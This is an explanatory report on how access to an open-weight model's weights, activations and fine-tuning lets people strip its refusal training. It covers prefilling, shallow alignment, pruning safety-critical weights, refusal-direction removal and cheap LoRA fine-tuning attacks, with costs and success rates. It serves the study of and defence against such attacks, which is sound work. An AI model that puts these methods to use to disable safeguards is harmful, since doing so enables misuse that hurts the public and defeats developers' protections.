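# What access to a model's weights and activations allows against its alignment

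## Levels of access to a model and what each one allows

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples among language models include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers keep the parameters on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API), as Anthropic does with Claude. Developers usually train both kinds of model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. How well this training holds depends on the user's access, because a user who has the parameters can change the model itself instead of having to find a prompt that the training doesn't cover.

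Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones for this to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. According to the report, open release lets researchers study models they could never afford to train, small developers adapt them to neglected languages, and hospitals and law firms run them without sending private data to anyone. These uses rely on the same access that lets a user remove a model's refusals.

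### From a request to an answer

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the model's units and stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input.

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers. Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector. In Llama 3 8B, a small model that researchers often use, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer of the model adds its output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention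 brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "customers" can come to reflect the word "phishing". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Writing x for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes:

x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + feedforward(x)

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers. Anything that a person with access to the activations adds to the stream or subtracts from it also carries forward to later layers.

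After the last layer (the 32nd, in Llama 3 8B) the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. If the developer's training has worked, the model assigns most of the probability after the phishing request to openings such as "I can't", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening.

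Training sets the weights by means of gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen score would change if a given number inside the model went up slightly. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the score is the model's error L in predicting the next token of existing text, and the computer repeatedly nudges every weight w a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

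w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and continues any sort of text, harmful or not. Post-training then adjusts the same weights with far less computation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These methods produce the model's post-training alignment, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

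Anyone who downloads a finished model gets the results of pretraining without having to run it, and can repeat the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute, with their own examples. They can also compute gradients of any score they like. Gradients with respect to the weights show how to retrain the model, gradients with respect to the activations show which internal values to alter, and gradients with respect to the input show which changes to a prompt would make a chosen answer more likely.

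### Describing an attacker

A claim that a safeguard is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge. The most relevant goal here is what NIST calls "misuse enablement", which means getting around technical restrictions that a model's owner has placed on its use.

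The term "white-box" can describe what someone knows about a system or what they can do with it. NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker is someone with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define white-box access as the ability to see the weights, activations and gradients, and to fine-tune the model. They class access to training data, code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. The second definition suits open-weight models better, because most people who download one get the weights without the data. Knowledge still matters, because an attacker who knows which defence the developer used can design an attack around it.

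Budget is the part that published results most often leave vague. Researchers count it in training steps, tokens, computing time or human effort, and these units are hard to convert into one another. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

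### Four levels of access

Much of the careful writing about access comes from research on how much an outside auditor needs to see. Attackers face the same technical limits, so the distinctions between levels of access apply to them too.

| Level | What the user can read | What the user can change | Who can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning | The prompt, and often simple settings such as how random the choice of tokens is | The company hosting the model, which can filter, log and suspend |
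| Token probabilities and prefilling | Also the probabilities of some or all candidate tokens | Also the opening words of the answer | The hosting company, as above |
| Fine-tuning service run by the developer | The answers of the customised model | The weights, but only indirectly, through uploaded examples | The developer, which can also inspect the examples and test the customised model |
| Full weights | Weights, activations, gradients and all probabilities | Weights, activations, the choice of tokens and all surrounding software | Nobody, if the user owns the hardware; the cloud company, if the user rents it |

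Text-only access is black-box access in the strict sense: the user submits inputs and sees only the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, compares this to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component. Testing through prompts does find faults, but there are far too many possible prompts to search, and the user can learn almost nothing from a refusal about how close the model came to answering.

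Token probabilities supply some of that missing information. If a change of wording raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, the visible answer is still a refusal, but the user now knows that the change helped. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) warns that evaluators who receive probabilities may also be able to work out the width of the model's internal vectors. This is possible because, as described above, every set of logits is one fixed matrix times a residual-stream vector. However many sets a person collects, they vary in only as many independent ways as that vector has entries.

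Prefilling means writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting the model continue from them. It works because the generating loop treats all earlier text the same way, whether the model or a person wrote it. NIST describes a weaker technique, prefix injection, in which the user asks in the prompt for an affirmative opening. The model may decline that request, whereas prefilling puts the opening in place directly. A hosting company can withhold or withdraw prefilling, but anyone who runs the weights can always use it.

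A fine-tuning service lets customers upload examples, trains a private copy of the model on them and answers queries from that copy, without giving customers the weights. Sources disagree about how to classify this access. Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, an intermediate category, and reserve the white-box label for fine-tuning with a custom loss function, where the user also chooses the score that training optimises. Casper and colleagues' 2024 table includes fine-tuning only at the white-box end. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, calls the service a black-box interface because an attacker can only upload data and observe outputs. NIST groups it with open weights under "model control" because both let an outsider modify parameters. Each label is reasonable for its purpose,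 since the service lets users change the model much as open weights do, but they see only its outputs and the provider can monitor them, as with a chat window.

The four levels of access don't form a strict order. Full weights include the other three, since a user who has them can compute token probabilities, prefill any answer and fine-tune the model at will. But a service can offer fine-tuning without revealing token probabilities, or reveal them without offering fine-tuning.

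With the full weights, a user can stop the computation after any layer, read the residual stream, alter it and run the remaining layers on the altered version, which changes the model's behaviour for one answer. The user can also make a permanent change by editing or retraining the weights, and can pass the new file on to others. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls both "tampering", a useful term for distinguishing them from attacks that work only through the input. A licence may forbid some of this, as Meta's restricts certain uses of Llama, but nothing in the file enforces it.

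Someone can have deep access to a model without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model, including computing gradients and fine-tuning, but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues likewise expect that evaluators could do much of this work through an API. The developer can then keep a record of the session and end it. A user who downloads the weights has the same depth of access, but the developer cannot end it.

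Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls an inference provider. These customers get only the access the company sells, perhaps just text, and the company can see their traffic. But they can always download the model's weights instead.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have all the technical powers in the table's last row, over a model that is probably more capable than those with published weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, but judged that security at some developers may not stop a sophisticated attacker.

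### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Some protections exist only in the model's weights. The developer may have filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learned it. Post-training may have taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and adversarial training may have strengthened those refusals with examples of known attacks. Unlearning methods try to suppress knowledge the model has already acquired. A downloaded copy keeps all of these protections, and it refuses much as it did on the developer's own machines until someone tampers with it. Refusals are especially easy to remove because of how post-training changes the weights.

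External safeguards are programs and procedures around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, identity checks, and limits on what an AI agent can access. None of them is in the weights. A developer can publish its filter with the model, which helps a company building a legitimate product protect it against misuse by customers. But the filter does not constrain the person running the model, who can leave it switched off. In the 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

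A protection is internal to the model only if it still operates when someone loads the weights into their own software. Some developers monitor a model's activations for signs of a harmful request, but this protection is external because a separate program on the developer's servers reads the activations and acts on them. Watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made, can be internal or external. Some depend on a special way of choosing tokens, and these disappear when a user chooses tokens in the ordinary way. Developers can train other identifying marks into the weights, and removing those takes some tampering.

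### What the attacker is after

The same access can serve different goals, and a defence that blocks one may be irrelevant to another.

Attackers most often want the model to answer requests it refuses. The model already has the knowledge to answer, so they only need to change its behaviour. Researchers measure an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under that attack, as scored by a judge. Such attacks are common outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

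An attacker may instead want knowledge that the developer tried to remove. Researchers test for this by measuring accuracy, because a model can comply with a request and still give a wrong answer. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology, which they measured with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The best method overall, representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text, lowered the score to 26%. The strongest of five attacks through the prompt raised it only to 28%, while the strongest of six tampering attacks raised it to 66%. A tester with only text access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though tampering recovered most of the lost score. The experiment used a small model, and a multiple-choice test measures recall,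 not the ability to carry anything out.

The remaining goal is to give the model a harmful ability it never had. The attacker must then bring something from outside, usually training data, and the expertise to choose it. Casper and colleagues cite image generators as the clearest precedent: modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the need for data really is. (Li and colleagues also cover attackers who plant a hidden trigger in a model and distribute it. Their victims are the model's other users, which makes it a different problem.)

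In practice, recovering old knowledge and teaching new knowledge can look alike. Some of the fine-tuning attacks by Che and colleagues used biology papers, so part of the regained score could in principle come from new learning. The best evidence against this is speed, since they found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. That is very little training for learning a subject, but quite plausibly enough to uncover knowledge the model still had.

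## Why post-training alignment can be undone

Post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but this mostly affects whether the model uses its knowledge and removes little of it. Language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and Casper and colleagues point out that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards.

If this is right, a model should still give competent answers after its refusals are removed. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, tested this while building a defence against refusal removal. He took eight recent models from five families, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and collected hazardous requests that each model refused every time. He then removed the refusals by editing the weights and had a language model grade the new answers for detail and technical correctness. Every model produced answers that passed,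 though in at least one model without his defence, about a quarter or more of the answers contained an error that the grader considered fatal to the procedure. Refusal is easier to remove than knowledge, since a simple edit to the weights removes refusal, while Russinovich found no published edit of the same kind that removes a chosen ability without destroying the model.

### Most of the change is in the first few words

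The best-known explanation starts from the way a model writes. Because it produces one token at a time, the probability π of a whole answer y to a request x is a product with one factor for each of the answer's T tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering the probability of any of its tokens, given the tokens before it. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and safety training cuts it to 0.0005. The whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same. But if that first token appears anyway, by chance or because someone typed it in, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before safety training.

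Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models come close to this extreme, and called the problem shallow safety alignment. They compared the aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position k in the answer they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

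D_k = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

Here v runs over the vocabulary and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k. The divergence is zero when both models make the same prediction. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

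Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the base models the start of a refusal. Base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no set opening, but to 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains many refusals, so a base model can finish one that has been started for it. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings likely. Aligned models rely on a few stock phrases, and the chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

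Ordinary training also does little to change how a model behaves later in an answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces, and once the model has learned to refuse from the first word, it rarely produces a partly harmful answer that training could penalise.

There is a mathematical reason as well. In supervised fine-tuning the loss at each position is −log p_r, where p_r is the probability of the correct next token r. Its gradient with respect to the logit zᵢ is

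∂(−log p_r)/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i = r, and pᵢ otherwise

If the base model already gives the correct token a probability close to 1, all these values are close to 0 and training barely changes the weights. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proved a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The later words of a refusal follow so naturally from its opening that most of the learning happens at the start. In base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off well short of the near-certainty that the proof assumes. The theory therefore explains why learning is concentrated in the early tokens, but it doesn't show that learning stops after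 them.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation, in which early tokens receive stronger gradients because of their position, since every later prediction depends on them. If the cause is instead how predictable the tokens are, a developer can create a strong training signal deep inside an answer by putting a refusal where the base model would never expect one.

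### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse even after it had started a harmful answer. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The training raised the probability of the refusal given the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, as in normal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. When k was above zero, the examples switched from instructions to an apology more abruptly than a human writer normally would. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its original answers.

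| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Divergence from the base model on later tokens also rose, as intended, and usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers the judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

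But the protection weakens further into an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied the first 500 tokens of harmful answers to a version of Gemma 2 9B trained in this way. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3%. Lyu and colleagues also found that a response can turn harmful after a long stretch of refusal, and they conclude that models should learn to recover at any point in a response.

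The recovery-trained Llama remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although the attack success rate was lower in several cases. Qi and colleagues then tried a loss function that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 88.9% of harmful requests with the standard loss and 4.6% with the new one. This is good evidence that much of the alignment depends on the opening tokens. But the defence works only for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself. It does not protect open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can choose a different loss function.

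### A small share of the weights

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the weights themselves. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to find weights that matter for refusing and for little else. They gave each weight Wᵢⱼ an importance score:

I(Wᵢⱼ) = | Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ |

A weight's score estimates how much the loss L on a set of answers would change if the weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues scored each weight on refusals and on ordinary answers, then selected the weights that were important for refusals but not for ordinary answers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

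The result depended on separating a weight's importance for safety from its importance for the model's other tasks. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy fell to about 35%. A model has to process a request before it can decline it, so refusing uses many of the same weights as everything else the model does, and only a small fraction of the weights serve refusal alone.

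A related experiment removed combinations of weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. The matrices in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 such components. Removing fewer than 100, again while sparing those needed for ordinary answers, disabled much of the model's refusal. In one test, the researchers removed only six, and the model answered 71% of harmful requests while its general accuracy remained at 58%. They counted an attack as successful whenever the response lacked typical refusal phrases, so these figures measure the loss of refusal, not the quality of the harmful answers.

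Although refusal depends on few weights, a developer can't reliably protect it by keeping those weights fixed. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 harmless examples, after which it answered 91% of harmful requests, whether all the weights were free to change or the 48% most important for safety were frozen. Freezing helped somewhat when they used only 10 examples. Their explanation for the failure is that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original mechanism. Refusal's dependence on few weights therefore explains why deleting them works, but it can't fully explain why fine-tuning does.

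Later work has found similar concentrations, though not always in the same place. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite studies that trace safety behaviour to 50 attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of each layer), to 5% of neurons and even to one neuron. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) instead emphasises the feed-forward layers and the middle of the network. Where researchers locate safety behaviour depends partly on the model and on which components they examine.

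*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) disabled the attention heads most important for reasoning. The model's reasoning suffered, but its safety behaviour survived. Wei and colleagues had instead removed refusal while keeping most general ability.

### Reverting towards pretraining

Another explanation concerns the amount of data behind each stage of training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic": when something disturbs them, they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. It considers a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller amount of new data D₃. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model fits the first two, then

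dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, training on new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as it changes the fit to the pretraining data. The theorem assumes a statistical distribution for the data and treats the model as fitting all three datasets together. Real training goes through them in order, and recent examples can have an outsized effect.

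The experiments only partly support the idea. Ji and colleagues trained base models in three successive stages and kept a copy after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in every comparison, which they take as a sign that returning to the original behaviour is easier. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later copies had also been through the earlier state, which could make the earlier answers easier to learn.

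In a further test, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training became unsafe fastest, and then the decline slowed. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. Elasticity predicts these results, but they don't prove that anything pulled the models back, because unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly.

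Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is more persuasive on this point, because the model stopped refusing even though their 50 examples contained nothing harmful. The model complied in every example, though, which may have taught it to comply in general. Elasticity is a plausible description of what happens, but the evidence that it is a separate mechanism is weaker than the evidence for shallow alignment.

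### Recognising harm without refusing

Safety training might also improve a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and an attack might destroy that ability along with the refusals. Research on activations suggests that the ability and the refusals can be separated. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting tokens that chat software adds.

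Activations at the first point clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to give the wrong response. Activations at the second point clustered by whether the model would refuse. So when the model accepted a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first point and those for harmless requests at the second.

To test whether these patterns had different effects, the researchers computed a direction for each by subtracting the average activations for one group of requests from those for another. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse it. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, worded so that the model would answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the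 refusal direction generally left it at "No", so this direction produced refusals without changing the model's assessment of the request.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. The fine-tuning had mainly broken the connection between that signal and refusal.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) later reported that a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the instruction tracked the instruction's last token in 71 of 75 training runs. Part of an apparent harm signal could therefore reflect differences in punctuation or phrasing, so measurements of it call for some caution. After an adjustment for the last token, models from the same training recipe still agreed closely on the remaining signal, which suggests that the last token doesn't explain all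 of it. The results from Zhao and colleagues' question about harm are also harder to explain this way, because they show how the direction affects the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues found related evidence in a wider range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. They inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn partway through a response and trained a linear classifier on the activations at those tokens. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy. The signal was present even in a small DeepSeek model that seldom refused to continue a harmful answer. These results show that the activations contain information about harmfulness, though the model may not use it.

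*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that addresses this separation by tying the two directions together, so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises harm. But the new connection is also part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can try to undo it.

### Newer and larger models

Much of this research used small models from 2023 and 2024. The experiments on sparse safety regions by Wei and colleagues and on elasticity by Ji and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for models ten or a hundred times larger. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, considers findings on shallow alignment and refusal directions established only for the model families tested.

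Shallow alignment has the best support beyond that range. Zhang and colleagues found that supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open-weight models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable closed model from 2025, was more resistant but still refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described shallow alignment as normal in current models.

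Experimental methods can extend the effect of safety training deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and that most of this advantage persisted between tokens 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds a large difference from the base model throughout the response. Whether the effects of such training are also harder to remove from the weights is a separate question.

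Refusal may also be more spread out inside newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one refusal direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Removing more directions, up to five, kept raising the success rate. How a developer trains refusals seems to matter as much as model size. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in different ways and found that examples with explicit safety reasoning spread the refusal signal more evenly across the layers in two of them. But none of their methods distributed refusal widely while also preserving general ability and keeping the model's behaviour easy for developers to correct.

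The stock phrases that Qi and colleagues noticed may be part of the cause. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the concentrated refusal of a 1-billion-parameter model to training examples that nearly all began the same way. Similar openings produce similar gradients, which push the activations in a few directions. Varied openings could spread the changes out and make refusal harder to remove, but it is not yet known whether this works in large models.

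A model with more refusal directions isn't necessarily more robust. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly different, but strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests. The remaining refusals were mostly for other reasons, such as an incomplete request or one beyond the model's abilities, and an attacker has little need to remove those.

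*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent releases such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 with their predecessors and concludes that abliteration is "not uniformly" getting harder. It also notes that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may not need to remove them all. Russinovich likewise accepts that refusal in newer models involves more than one direction, but he still removed it from all eight models he tested, including one with 122 billion parameters.

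## Removing refusals by further training

Developers use fine-tuning to teach refusals, and anyone who has the weights can use it to remove them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote both uses as one formula. Given prompts xᵢ, each paired with an answer aᵢ, the computer looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes those answers as likely as possible:

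minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

A company can train a chatbot further on example answers to make it write in the company's house style, and an attacker can use the same method with different answers to make it stop refusing.

### Why a small change is enough

Because safety alignment is shallow, training on a harmful answer mainly has to correct the first few words. By the gradient formula in the previous section, training pushes up the logit of a correct token with probability p with a strength of 1 − p. That strength is 0.9995 for an opening word with a probability of 0.0005, but only 0.1 for a later word that already has a probability of 0.9. Answers to different requests also often begin alike, so their pushes on the opening words add up, while their pushes on later words point in many directions. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 2 mostly kept refusing after training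 on 100 harmful examples when the loss function protected the first five tokens of its answers.

The change can also be small in the number of values it involves. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning cheaply. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. For an input x, the output h becomes:

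h = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8. Then A is 8 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 8, so the adapter has 65,536 numbers to train, 0.39% of the 16,777,216 in W. A computes eight numbers from the input, and B turns each into a vector to add to the output. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

Eight measurements per matrix are enough to disable much of Llama 2's refusal. Wei and colleagues did this by removing only six components from each matrix, a change of rank six that a rank-8 adapter can reproduce exactly. Training may not find this change or an equally good one, but in practice it usually finds a change that works.

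Because W doesn't change, the computer can store it at low precision to save memory. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 to 80 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and at least 35 at 4 bits, so it can fit on a single large graphics processor (GPU).

### The first attacks and their costs

Qi and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could change only through the company's fine-tuning service. They tested the models on 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibited and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Ten harmful training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2's share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five updates to the weights. It reached 80.3% with 50 examples and was no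 higher with 100.

Training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. In another test, training on ten innocuous conversations written to make the model put obedience first raised the share of harmful requests it answered from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, applied the same idea to eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 examples and about an hour of GPU time. The original models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions, and the altered models to between 98% and 99.5%. All the training examples were in English, but the altered Llama 2 13B also answered 98.5% of the questions when asked in Chinese and 92.5% when asked in French.

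The models' general ability stayed about the same. Each model's average score on six standard tests changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points, though a few models lost about six points on a single test.

Lermen and colleagues then showed that the attack worked on the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They used an adapter and one GPU, and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples, which they did not publish. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5. The altered model scored 63% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 62% for the original.

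Costs soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals of Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and those of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It puts the computing time for such attacks at hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The resulting adapter takes up less than 100 megabytes, so once one person has trained it, anyone with a copy of the model can download and attach it.

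These prices are for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Russinovich lists Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes. Fine-tuning it therefore takes many GPUs and costs more, though still very little compared with training it from scratch.

### Harmless training data

A user can weaken a model's refusals by accident. In the same 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained both models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. A single pass through the data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from about 5% to 32% with one collection and to 24% with another. Llama 2's rate rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%. The researchers suggested that the new training might erase some of the safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it.

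Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a form of the first explanation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

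How much the training weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. In the main experiment, the researchers trained seven models with adapters. A collection of general instructions weakened refusal in all 21 versions, and a collection of coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. Maths word problems weakened it in only three, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, and medical exam questions in none. Two models lost more of their refusals when the researchers trained all the weights than when they used adapters.

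Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had removed the distinction between harmful and harmless requests from the models' activations. They fitted a linear classifier to each original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions, by 97% to 113% of the original distance, even in a version that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. But at the last formatting token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Versions that had lost more separation there answered more harmful requests.

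So the lost refusals can't be due to the model forgetting the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, at least in the sense that a classifier can measure. The training instead weakened the link between that distinction and the model's answer, as Zhao and colleagues had found after training on harmful examples.

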